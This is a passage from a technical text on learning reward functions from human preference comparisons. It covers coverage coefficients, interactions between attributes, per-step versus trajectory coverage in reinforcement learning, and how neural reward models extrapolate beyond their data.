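where both errors on the right are mean squared errors on the data. The factor ν_joint is the largest density ratio for combinations, and ν_complex is the largest ratio for the complex attribute alone. If ν_joint is 1,000, ν_complex is 2, e_simple is 0.0001 and e_total is 0.01, the bound is 0.24. The standard bound, ν_joint times e_total, is 10.

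The improvement depends on learning the simple part much more accurately than the whole. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that least squares does this under a further condition, which lets the complex function absorb any error in the simple function that the complex attribute can predict. Their bound is infinite for combinations that never appear in the data, so it complements Dong and Ma's theorem rather than replacing it.

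### A limited interaction

Additivity may be nearly true without being exactly true. In the running example, the only possible departure is an interaction, a multiple of ab.

As before, a limit on the interaction keeps the error modulus finite even when (1,1) is absent from the data. If the class allows the interaction to be wrong by at most W in either direction, then

ω(t) = 2t + W.

With t = 0.05 and W = 0.1, the modulus is 0.2.

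If (1,1) makes up 1% of the data, the comparisons themselves also limit the interaction. With no other limit, the class contains every reward on the four types of response, so it is the unrestricted class and ω(t) = 7.04t. For smaller W, separating the interaction from the part that the two weights can imitate gives

ω(t) = 1.91√(t² − 0.0183W²) + 0.917W, for W up to 7.1t.

The table compares the two cases at two levels of data error. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

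| Limit W on the interaction error | (1,1) absent, t = 0.05 | (1,1) absent, t = 0.005 | (1,1) at 1%, t = 0.05 | (1,1) at 1%, t = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| No limit | infinite | infinite | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Raising W moves the class continuously from the additive case to the unrestricted one. If the data never include (1,1), an error of W remains no matter how many comparisons of the same kind people supply. But the limit stops mattering with enough comparisons if even 1% of the data is (1,1).

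The remaining error can grow quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose the data vary one attribute at a time, starting from a response with none of 20 attributes, and the target response has all 20. If the interaction within each of the 190 pairs can change the reward by up to 0.1, the error can reach 19, even without interactions among three or more attributes. Grouping attributes that probably interact removes the error from interactions within the group, but the data must then contain the combinations of those attributes.

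Dong and Ma give a more general bound for classes that only approximate the true reward. Let m be the mean squared error of the best function in the class, weighting the data and the target equally. Any other function in the class has a mean squared error on the target of at most (8τ + 4)m plus 4τ times its mean squared error on the data. In the running example, τ is 9. If the true reward contains an unmodelled interaction of 0.1, the best additive reward is off by 0.03 on each type of response in the data and by 0.01 on (1,1), so m = 0.0005. The first term of the bound is then 0.038, which corresponds to an error of about 0.19 in the reward. The direct calculation gives 0.1. The general bound is looser because its proof allows for several worst cases that cannot all occur at once.

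In both calculations, the size of the departure from additivity on the target is an assumption. Comparisons without (1,1) cannot test it.

### Learning interactions from one attribute at a time

Recent work shows that some data contain information about unseen interactions if the noise in the outcomes has a particular form. The idea comes from *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023), a method that fits the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. *Engression* assumes that random noise is added before the nonlinear function is applied, not after.

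Suppose an outcome is exp(x₁ + x₂ + noise), where the noise is standard normal and x₁ and x₂ are never active together in the data. If both were 1, the median outcome would be e², or about 7.4. If only x₁ is 1, the median is about 2.7, but noise above 1 pushes the outcome past 7.4 in roughly 16% of cases. We can therefore use the spread of outcomes to learn how the function behaves at values that normally only the combination would reach.

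Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) extend this idea to several attributes in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. Their model adds separate effects of each attribute to nonlinear functions of weighted sums, with noise inside the nonlinear functions. They prove that data with one active attribute at a time can determine the outcome distribution for every combination within the observed ranges. The proof assumes that the full outcome distribution is known for each single attribute and that the interaction part always increases with the noise. It also restricts the nonlinear functions to sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, and excludes pure polynomials. The neural networks they use in practice do not enforce all of these conditions, and the paper leaves finite-sample rates to future work.

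Comparison labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model lack this extra information. The model is equivalent to adding independent noise to each response's reward and choosing the response with the higher total. Because the noise is added after the reward is computed, two reward functions that give the same reward difference for every compared pair also predict the same distribution of labels. Numerical outcomes might reveal an interaction that these labels cannot if the noise enters inside the reward function.

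Šola and colleagues also tested how well plain additivity works. They trained models on the effects of single cancer drugs and evaluated them on combinations. The table shows the mean squared errors, with outcomes scaled by their standard deviation in the training data.

| Model | O'Neil drug screen | ALMANAC drug screen |
|---|---|---|
| Additive neural network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Unstructured neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
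| Šola and colleagues' interaction model | 1.05 | 0.82 |

The additive network beat the unstructured one on both screens, but modelling interactions improved predictions on only one of them. The additive network also beat the unstructured one on seven of eight tasks that involved predicting a machine-learning model's error from five settings, with 39 training examples per task. But on data from a gas turbine, where the training set was the 10% of observations with at most one variable far from its usual value, the additive network's error was 47.0, compared with 7.5 for the unstructured network and 1.3 for the interaction model.

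### Additivity in judgements of text

Whether human judgements of text are additive probably depends on the attributes, and the drug screen and turbine examples do not settle the question. Correct spelling and a clear layout may each improve an answer by about the same amount whether or not the other is present. The value of a source, however, depends on whether it supports the claim beside it. Length may interact with almost every other attribute, since extra detail helps only if it is relevant and correct.

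Additivity also depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward were the product of accuracy and clarity, its logarithm would be additive but the reward itself would not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so a designer cannot switch to a scale that makes the reward additive without changing the predicted choices. Every reward function in the class also gives equal rewards to any two responses with the same listed attributes. If people care about something missing from the list, the class does not contain the true reward, even if no attributes interact.

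A small amount of targeted data can test for an interaction. In the running example, additivity implies that people prefer (1,0) to (0,0) exactly as often as they prefer (1,1) to (0,1), because both comparisons add a source and change nothing else. If the rates are instead 73% and 60%, the reward gaps are about 1.0 and 0.4, and the interaction is about −0.6. With roughly 3,700 labels per comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about ±0.1 around the estimate. The estimate gives an empirical basis for W, but only for the kinds of prompts and responses tested.

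## Rewards that depend on the steps of a trajectory

For a robot or a game, designers often assume that the reward of a trajectory is a sum of rewards for its separate steps:

r(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H).

Here s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h of the trajectory τ, and H is the horizon, or number of steps. Rewards in this stepwise class are additive, like those in the previous section, but they sum over steps instead of attributes. People still compare whole trajectories, so the labels depend only on each trajectory's total reward. It is not obvious whether the data must then cover the target policy's whole trajectories or only its individual steps.

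The per-step ratio, C_step, measures coverage of individual steps. It is the target policy's probability of a state-action pair at a given step divided by the data's probability of the same pair at that step, maximized over all steps, states and actions. It never exceeds the trajectory ratio R, because a pair's probability at a step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it at that step.

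The per-step ratio can be far smaller than R. Suppose there is one state and two actions, each action in the data comes from an independent fair coin flip, and the target policy always takes a₁. The per-step ratio is 2 for any horizon H, but the trajectory ratio R is 2^H, which is about 1,000 for 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ for 50. If the actions in the data depend on one another, R can be infinite with only two steps.

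### Two covered steps and no information

Zhan and colleagues use such a case to show that per-step coverage is not always enough. The simplest version of their Theorem 2 has one state and H = 2. Half of the trajectories in the data are (a₁, a₂) and half are (a₂, a₁). One possible reward gives a point each time the policy takes a₁, and the other gives a point for each a₂.

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total if a₁ earns the points | Total if a₂ earns the points |
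|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁, a₁) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (a₁, a₂) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (a₂, a₁) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (a₂, a₂) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears in half of the data at each step, so the per-step ratio is 2 for every target policy that always takes the same action. But both trajectories in the data have a total reward of 1 under either reward function. Each comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, and the true reward function can't be identified from any number of labels.

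The learner therefore has a loss of at least 1 under one of the two rewards. Any trajectory's totals under the two rewards add up to 2, and the best policy for each reward earns 2, so any policy's two losses also add up to 2. The coefficient C is infinite because the wrong reward has no error on the data but gives the best trajectory a total that is 2 too low.

The full theorem covers every horizon of at least two steps and every limit C_step > 1 on the per-step ratio. For some problem within the limit, the expected loss is at least a constant times min{C_step − 1, 1}, however many comparisons people supply. Zhan and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage cannot replace trajectory coverage without additional assumptions. They suggest assumptions about the structure of the reward, although the rewards in the counterexample are already stepwise.

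### A lemma that needs only per-step coverage

A later result appears to contradict this theorem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, bound the error on the target's trajectories using only the per-step ratio. They assume that a Markov policy μ collected the data. Such a policy chooses each action using only the current state and the step number, regardless of how it reached that state. For any stepwise error function g, their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that

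E_π[g(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_step · E_μ[g(τ)²].

The published proof gives c = 7,425. With a per-step ratio of 2, the bound is lower than the one from the trajectory ratio only for horizons of 29 steps or more. The bound is useful because it grows as H³ rather than exponentially in H.

The lemma is surprising because errors on separate steps can cancel. A reward might be 5 too high on one step and 5 too low on another, so that the total is correct on every trajectory in the data. The total would be wrong for a target policy that took only one of those steps.

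To see why this cannot happen, take a state s that appears often in the data at step h, and split each trajectory through it into a prefix, before s, and a suffix, from s onwards. Under a Markov policy, the suffix is independent of the prefix given s. If the prefix error were sometimes 5 and sometimes 0, the suffix error would have to be −5 in the first case and 0 in the second to keep the total near zero, which would make the suffix depend on the prefix. The prefix error must therefore be close to a single value b(s) on nearly all data trajectories through s, and the suffix error must be close to −b(s).

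Suppose action a leads from s to another well-visited state s′. The prefix that ends at s′ is the prefix that ends at s plus one step, so the error on that step must be close to b(s′) − b(s). Along a trajectory made of such steps, these differences telescope to zero, because b is zero at both ends, where the first prefix and the last suffix are empty. Only a small discrepancy remains at each step.

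The argument applies to any combination of steps that fit this pattern, even if the target policy combines them in new ways. The remaining steps are rare in the data, and the target policy takes them at most C_step times as often. Summing their probabilities over the trajectory contributes a factor of H. The small discrepancies can add up over H steps, which contributes a factor of H² after squaring.

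Suppose a robot enters a left or right corridor at step 1 and crosses it at step 2. A fitted reward could be 5 too high for entering the left corridor and 5 too low for crossing it. The rewards for both steps would be wrong, but the total would be right on every route, because the robot cannot cross the left corridor without entering it. Errors in the additive reward for long answers with several sources were not guaranteed to cancel in this way, because a policy could write a long answer without sources.

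Errors that telescope do not change which policy is best, so a reward can be wrong at every step and still rank policies correctly. Jia and colleagues prove a related result about replacing the reward with an advantage function. An action's advantage is the gain from taking it and then following a baseline policy, compared with following the baseline from the start. A policy's average total advantage equals its value minus the baseline's value. Replacing the reward with the baseline's expected future reward after each action can instead select the wrong policy, because it counts later rewards again at each step. In a two-step example from the same paper, the policy selected this way falls 1/3 short of the best total reward of 1.

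### A tighter bound for policy values

The lemma bounds a mean square, but FREEHAND needs only the average error. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplify the proof of Jia and colleagues and reduce its dependence on the horizon. Ren and Xie, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, take the following version from that work:

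(E_π[g(τ)])² ≤ H · C_step · E_μ[g(τ)²].

A short argument gives a similar bound on the coefficient C. Assume that both sides of each comparison and the reference distribution come from one Markov policy μ. Let A_h(s, a) be the advantage of action a at step h, with μ as the baseline and the error function g as the reward. The difference in average error between the target and the data is the sum of the target's average advantages:

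E_π[g] − E_μ[g] = E_π[A₁] + … + E_π[A_H].

As a data trajectory unfolds, each action changes its expected total error by A_h. These changes are uncorrelated, and randomness in the environment only adds variance, so

E_μ[A₁²] + … + E_μ[A_H²] ≤ Var_μ(g) = ‖g‖²/2.

Let χ_h² be the chi-squared divergence between the target's and the data's state-action pairs at step h. Each A_h averages zero over the data, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its average under the target by √(χ_h² · E_μ[A_h²]). Applying the inequality again across the steps gives

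C² ≤ (χ₁² + … + χ_H²)/2 ≤ H(C_step − 1)/2.

The middle expression is the bound from the previous section for independent attributes. The same formula holds for the steps of a trajectory, which can depend on one another, because the Markov property provides enough independence. The target policy does not have to be Markov. If the environment's dynamics are known, FREEHAND needs on the order of κ² · H · C_step · log(|G|/δ)/ε² comparisons.

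The table shows these results for the example in which a fair coin determines each action in the data and the target always takes a₁. The per-step ratio is always 2, and the bound for stepwise rewards is exact.

| Steps | Trajectory ratio | C for stepwise rewards | C for unrestricted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.24 | 22.6 |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 3.16 | 724 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 5 | about 2.4 × 10⁷ |

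### Why the two results are compatible

This explanation comes from comparing the two proofs; neither paper states it. The counterexample has only one state, so a Markov policy must choose the second action independently of the first. But in the data, the second action is always the opposite of the first. No Markov policy produces this data, so the lemma does not apply to it. The error on the suffix always cancels the error on the prefix, which the lemma's proof rules out for data from a Markov policy.

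If the actions at the two steps were independent, with a₁ and a₂ still equally likely at each, all four trajectories would have probability 1/4. The two candidate rewards differ by 2 on (a₁, a₁), by 2 in the opposite direction on (a₂, a₂), and not at all on the mixed trajectories. Their mean squared difference would then be 2, compared with 0 in the counterexample. One comparison in eight would be between (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂), and in those comparisons people would prefer (a₁, a₁) about 88% of the time under one reward and 12% under the other.

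Coverage worsens gradually between these extremes. For a target that always takes a₁, the next table shows coverage at different frequencies of the second action differing from the first.

| Second action differs from the first | Per-step ratio | Trajectory ratio | C for stepwise rewards | Comparisons needed, relative to independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
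| 90% | 2 | 20 | 2.24 | 5 times |
| 99% | 2 | 200 | 7.07 | 50 times |
| 100% | 2 | infinite | infinite | no number suffices |

The per-step ratio is the same in every row, so it cannot reveal the problem. Including the first action in the state would make the data policy Markov, but the per-step ratio would then be infinite because the data contain no case of taking a₁ after a₁.

Pooling data from several policies can produce the same failure. A policy that always takes a₁ and then a₂ and one that always takes a₂ and then a₁ are both Markov, because a Markov policy may use the step number. A dataset with half of its trajectories from each is the counterexample. Real datasets may combine trajectories from different people or from successive versions of a policy, so the Markov assumption can fail even if every contributor satisfies it.

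The bound still holds for pooled data if one contributor covers the target policy alone. Suppose a Markov policy supplies a share w of the trajectories and has per-step ratio C_step. The variance of g over the whole dataset is at least w times its variance over that policy's trajectories, so C² is at most H(C_step − 1)/(2w) when that policy's trajectories serve as the reference. In the counterexample, neither contributor takes a₁ at both steps, so neither covers the target.

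### Learning a policy from comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend their lemma to comparisons of two trajectories by joining them end to end into a single trajectory of 2H steps and negating the rewards in the second half. The total reward of the joined trajectory is the difference in total reward between the original two, so the lemma applies directly.

Their preference theorem assumes that both trajectories come from the same Markov policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that total rewards lie between 0 and V. Let r̂ be the maximum-likelihood reward. For any two policies, the average absolute error of r̂ on the reward gap between their trajectories is at most of order

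H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √(C_step · log(|G|/δ)/N),

where C_step is the larger of the two policies' per-step ratios. An algorithm that simply optimises r̂ still needs all-policy coverage. The paper proves a similar bound for DPO. It also gives a pessimistic algorithm with a single-policy guarantee, but that algorithm uses a numerical total for each trajectory instead of comparisons.

Ren and Xie obtain a single-policy guarantee for both kinds of label. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly and alternates between two operations:

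1. Choose a stepwise reward and a critic, which estimates the future reward after each action. Together they should make the current policy look as poor as possible relative to the data policy, subject to penalties for fitting the labels badly and for inconsistency between the critic and the reward.
2. Raise the probability of actions that the critic rates highly.

The returned policy picks one of the successive policies at random and follows it for the whole trajectory. OPAC replaces FREEHAND's search over all policies with a series of simple updates, although the first operation can still be hard for a complex class. The guarantee also requires that the critic class can represent the policies' values and the result of a one-step update under every candidate reward.

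With numerical totals for n trajectories and step rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of order

H² · √(C_step/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where C_step refers only to the optimal policy. Reducing the loss to ε takes about H⁴ · C_step/ε² trajectories. The pessimistic algorithm of Jia and colleagues would need about H times as many on the same reward scale. For preferences, OPAC replaces the squared error on totals with the logistic loss on comparisons, and Ren and Xie show that the leading term keeps the same dependence on H and C_step.

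The preference bound also contains constants that depend on the comparison model, and these can matter more than H². If each step can earn up to 1 point, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the link constant κ for a gap of that size grows exponentially with H and is about 22,000 at 10 steps. The number of comparisons is therefore polynomial in H only if total rewards stay within a fixed range on the scale that determines people's choices.

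For numerical totals, Ren and Xie prove a lower bound of order H²/√n that holds even when C_step is at most 2, each step has only one state and two actions, and the transitions are deterministic. A rough calculation explains the rate. A single label for the whole trajectory can have noise of order H, so one can estimate the effect of one step's action from n labels only to within about H/√n. Choosing the wrong action at a constant fraction of the H steps then lowers the total reward by about H²/√n.

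The known lower bound for data that include every step's reward is H³/ε² trajectories, so labelling only the total reward adds a factor of H. The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithms of class sizes, which can also depend on H. If the class allows either action to be better at each step, it has at least 2^H members, so the logarithm of its size grows at least linearly with H.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between whole-trajectory labels and step labels can be exponential when the learner has to collect its own trajectories. The offline guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that the data already contain the steps the target policy needs.

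### When every step must succeed

So far, this section has assumed that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its step rewards. Many tasks are closer to a combination lock, where one wrong digit makes the rest worthless. In what Ren and Xie call the all-success outcome, each step reward is 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product, so it is 1 only if every step succeeds.

Suppose a lock has H digits, each 0 or 1, and the data choose every digit by a fair coin. The per-step ratio for the correct combination is 2, but a random trajectory opens the lock with probability 2^(−H). Almost every label is a failure, and a failed trajectory does not show which digits were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that every learner's worst expected loss on problems of this kind is at least

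¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

With 20 steps, bringing the loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 trajectories. Comparisons do not help, because people have no reason to prefer one failed trajectory to another.

The coefficient C reflects this difficulty. If the class contains one reward for each possible combination, the reward for a wrong combination differs from the true reward on only two of the 2^H trajectories. The squared data error is therefore 4/2^H, while the shortfall on the correct trajectory is 1. This gives C = 2^(H/2 − 1), or 512 for 20 steps. In the table above, C was only 3.16 for sums over 20 steps with the same data and the same kind of target.

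For outcomes between these extremes, Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much information about step rewards is lost. The numerator of both is the mean squared difference between two candidate step rewards on the data, summed over the steps. The *reward process coefficient*, here called A, is the largest ratio of this numerator to the mean squared difference between the outcomes that the two candidates imply for whole trajectories. It is large when very different step rewards produce nearly the same outcomes. In the lock example, two combinations that differ in every digit give a ratio of H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps.

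The *Bellman inverse coefficient*, here called B, measures how much differences in step rewards can shrink during planning, when a critic estimates an action's value by combining its immediate reward with the value of continuing. B is the largest ratio of the squared differences in step rewards to the squared differences in these estimates. For sums, the critic adds the two quantities, so changing the immediate reward by 0.5 changes the estimate by 0.5, and B is 1. For all-success outcomes, the critic multiplies them. If the chance of completing the remaining steps is 0.1, the same change in the reward changes the estimate by only 0.05. When every difference in the estimates is ten times smaller than the difference in rewards, the ratio is 100.

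The general version of OPAC has a loss of order

V²L · (H√(A · C_step/n) + H²√(B/n)),

apart from optimisation and approximation errors. V is the largest possible outcome, and L limits how sharply the combination rule responds to a step reward. The learner must know the rule, and it must be possible to apply the rule backwards from the last step, with each result depending linearly on the value of continuing. The number of trajectories is then polynomial in H if A, B, V and L are.

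It is sufficient for A to be finite, but not always necessary. A can be infinite even when a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards, because subtracting 0.5 from every reward at step 1 and adding 0.5 to every reward at step 2 changes the step rewards without changing any total. The separate theorem for sums does not need A, since accurate totals are enough to evaluate a policy.

### Text as a trajectory

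For a language model, each token is an action, and Yuan and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. At the last step, the state and action contain the whole response, so the ratio for that pair is π(y | x)/μ(y | x), the density ratio of the complete response. The per-step ratio is at least this large for every response and cannot exceed the trajectory ratio, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement essentially disappears for token-level DPO for this reason. They expect larger gains in areas such as robotics, where many different histories lead to the same state.

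The stepwise class also no longer restricts the reward, because any function of the complete response can be written as a stepwise reward that is zero for every token except the last. Without further limits on the class, C is therefore the unrestricted coefficient.

A coarser state could lower the per-step ratio. When a model writes a mathematical proof, for instance, the state might be the list of results established so far, which many texts would share. The lemma would then require both the reward of each step and the next step in the data to depend only on that list. But a language model conditions on every earlier token. If proofs that begin carefully also tend to end carefully, the prefix and suffix remain correlated given the list, and errors can go undetected in the data, as in the two-step counterexample.

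## Neural-network reward models

Most reward models for text are neural networks, typically a pre-trained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For text, assuming a stepwise reward adds no restriction, so any justified extrapolation has to come from the network itself. This depends on which weights training can change. If only the last layer can change, the class is linear and C = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). If every weight can change a little, the class is still roughly linear but has far more features than there are comparisons. If every weight can change freely, C is usually infinite once the target policy produces text outside the data, although trained networks tend to behave much better than this worst case.

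### A linear head on frozen features

A common way to fit preferences, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), is to freeze a pre-trained network and train only a small layer on top, the head. Anyone with access to the network can then calculate the coefficient without any preference labels:

1. Run the frozen network on both responses in each recorded pair, subtract their last-layer features to get z, and average zzᵀ over the pairs to get Σ.
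2. Sample responses from the target policy and from the reference distribution, and subtract their average features to get v.
3. Solve Σx = v and take the square root of v·x.

Sampling noise inflates the estimate of C. Suppose the target, the reference and both sides of each comparison share one distribution, so that the true C is 0. With M samples each from the target and the reference, the estimate of C² averages about d/M, where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, a typical width for a language model with eight billion parameters, 1,000 samples give an estimated C of about 2, and 100,000 samples give about 0.2. With this many features, Σ can be invertible only with at least 4,096 recorded pairs.

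The coefficient is valid only if some head on the frozen features can express the true reward, and poor features can make coverage look better than it is. In the running example, suppose the features record whether a response cites a source but not whether it includes a summary. C for the unseen response (1,1) then falls from 2 to 1, because the reward class can err in one fewer direction. But if each attribute adds 1 to the true reward, the best least-squares fit underestimates the reward of (1,1) relative to the reference by 1. Held-out comparisons would detect this misfit, since some responses in the data include a summary and others do not, but they would miss the absence of a feature that affects the reward only for responses outside the data, such as the interaction ab.

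The features also determine how a label on one pair affects other responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate the effect of one small gradient step on a comparison between a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. With frozen features φ, the reward of any other response y changes by a positive multiple of

φ(y) · (φ(a⁺) − φ(a⁻)).

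A response whose features are at right angles to every recorded gap therefore keeps its starting reward, however many labels people supply.

Razin and colleagues contrast this explicit reward model with the implicit reward that DPO defines through a policy's probabilities. Their theorem concerns single-token responses. Each token has its own row of weights in the policy's last layer, and training on a comparison of two tokens changes only their two rows, because their shared normalising factor cancels. The difference in reward between two unseen tokens therefore never changes, and the implicit model's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. Across tokens, the implicit model is as flexible as an unrestricted reward class. The explicit model eventually ranks an unseen pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs does.

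### Networks that stay close to their starting weights

Small changes in a network's weights θ change its reward almost linearly. Near the starting weights θ₀,

r_θ(y) ≈ r_θ₀(y) + ψ(y) · (θ − θ₀),

where ψ(y) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights at θ₀. This is a linear class with one feature per weight. The inner product K(y, y′) = ψ(y)·ψ(y′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For an infinitely wide network with suitable scaling, trained in very small steps, the kernel stays constant during training and the linear description becomes exact.

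With billions of features and thousands of comparisons, the data leave most directions open. Unlimited comparisons would not fully solve the problem, because a kernel with infinitely many features has directions in which the compared responses barely differ. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the eigenvalues of Σ, and let v₁, v₂, … be the components of v along its eigenvectors. The linear formula becomes

C² = v₁²/σ₁ + v₂²/σ₂ + …

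The eigenvalues shrink towards zero, so this sum is infinite unless the components of v shrink fast enough too.

A limit on the weights gives a finite bound on the error modulus ω(t), the largest shortfall among rewards with data error at most t. Suppose every reward in the class, including r*, has weights within a distance B of θ₀. The weight error u is the difference between two such vectors, so its length is at most 2B. If the data error is at most t, then uᵀΣu ≤ t², and for any λ > 0,

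uᵀ(Σ + λI)u ≤ t² + 4λB².

The matrix Σ + λI is always invertible, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

ω(t) ≤ √(t² + 4λB²) · √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v).

The number λ is called the ridge. Setting it to t²/(4B²) makes the two terms under the first root equal, and the bound becomes

ω(t) ≤ √2 · t · √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v).

The last factor replaces C, but it can grow as t shrinks because λ also shrinks. Directions whose eigenvalue is far above λ contribute almost the same amount as in the linear formula. As in the linear case, a direction that the data do not cover contributes a fixed amount, which here is 2√2 · B|vᵢ|.

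For example, let σᵢ = 1/i² and vᵢ = 1/i. Every term in the sum for C² is 1, so C is infinite. With the ridge, the sum is at most πB/t, which gives ω(t) ≤ √(2πBt). If B is 1, the bound is 0.25 at a data error of 0.01. Halving the bound requires a data error of 0.0025, or about 16 times as many comparisons, before accounting for the size of the class.

Kernel values are enough to calculate the ridge-adjusted norm, so there is no need to store billions of features. For N recorded pairs with feature gaps z₁ to z_N,

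vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v = (v·v − kᵀ(K_N + NλI)⁻¹k)/λ,

where k lists the inner products of v with the recorded gaps and K_N contains the inner products of the gaps with one another. The expression in brackets measures the part of v that the recorded gaps do not explain. With 10,000 comparisons, K_N has 10,000 rows and columns, whatever the size of the network.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use ridge regularization in the related problem of learning how a robot's state responds to its actions. Their bound depends on the number of directions the data occupy rather than the total number of features, so it can hold even with infinitely many features. However, it applies only if the target policy stays within those directions. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar coverage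 failure in image recognition. Training separated the digit classes in the data but left the unseen digits 5 to 9 mixed together in the space of gradient features.

The kernel description becomes less accurate as the weights move away from θ₀. Fine-tuning can change a network's features substantially, and a coefficient calculated at θ₀ then applies to a different function class from the one that training searched.

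### A hidden unit that is zero on the data

When all the weights can vary freely, a single hidden unit can make C infinite. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes relu(z) = max(0, z). Suppose x measures one property of a response, all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1, and the target policy always gives x = 2. The unit relu(x − 1) is zero on all the data and equals 1 at x = 2. If the class contains r* − relu(x − 1), this reward has no data error and a shortfall of 1, so C is infinite. Multiplying the unit by any k > 0 makes the shortfall k, still with no data error, so the error modulus is also infinite unless the weights are limited.

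One hidden unit can also compute the interaction ab that made C infinite in the running example, because relu(a + b − 1) equals ab on all four response types.

If the error function g has slope at most B and is zero on the data, its size at any point is at most B times the distance from the data. In the example, this bound is B at x = 2 and 9B at x = 10. If the slope limit instead applies to r and r* separately, g can have slope up to 2B, because r might rise as fast as r* falls.

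A small data error adds little to this bound in one dimension. Suppose the data are spread evenly over [0, 1], B is 1 and the root-mean-square error on reward gaps is 0.01. The worst-case error function stays near zero over most of the data and rises to about 0.05 in a narrow spike at the edge. The error at x = 2 is then at most about 1.05, and more comparisons reduce only the 0.05.

Upper bounds on the slope of a deep network are often too loose to be useful. Multiplying the maximum stretch factors of the layers gives a valid bound, but for ten layers that can each double a distance, that bound is already 1,024.

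### What training tends to select

Fitting the comparisons by gradient descent does not create errors like relu(x − 1). When all the data lie below x = 1, the unit's output and slope are zero at every data point, so its gradient is zero and its weights keep their starting values. Training therefore cannot correct those values if they are wrong.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of how trained networks predict outside their training data. It analyzes two-layer ReLU networks that fit numerical labels under the NTK assumptions. Along any straight line from the origin, such a network's predictions become linear, and at distance t the slope is within order 1/t of its final value. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to predictions outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

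This trend is right only if the true function is also linear along those lines. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. For linear functions, Xu and colleagues prove that a network extrapolates correctly if the data cover every direction from the origin. With d inputs, 2d well-chosen examples are enough, one on each side of the origin along each axis. A linear model needs only d examples, but a ReLU network needs examples on both sides because its slope can differ between them.

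*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that a reward model may learn to use length to predict preference. If people prefer longer answers up to 300 words, a network that continues the trend will still reward extra length at 3,000 words, whether or not people prefer answers that long.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) later found a different pattern on realistic inputs. It tested image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. As inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. In the networks examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on fixed bias terms. This does not contradict the linear trend, which appears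 when inputs grow ever larger along a line, because the paper mostly tested unfamiliar images and text rather than ever larger inputs.

Reverting to a constant would make a reward model cautious only if the constant were low. Training on comparisons does not ensure a low constant, because every constant reward predicts a 50% preference for each response. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this reversion, including adversarial inputs, which are optimised to mislead the network. Training a policy to maximise a fitted reward involves a similar optimisation.

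Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that architecture also affects how a network extrapolates. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each input. They prove that in infinitely wide fully connected networks without it, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit when averaged over random starting weights. Normalising one layer anywhere in such a network keeps this average bounded for every training set. In tests on three one-dimensional functions, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, and the theorem covers numerical labels rather than preferences.

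Their Proposition 3.4 shows that the worst prediction can be infinite, even with layer normalisation, if one considers every set of weights that minimises the training loss instead of only the weights that gradient descent reaches. C takes a similar worst case over the whole class, so normalisation alone does not make it finite.

One could define G as the set of rewards that training is likely to produce. C might then be finite, but realizability would require that set to contain the true reward. Ordinary training tends not to produce relu(x − 1), and leaving it out of G would violate realizability if people's preferences do change at x = 1.

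### Searching for the worst reward

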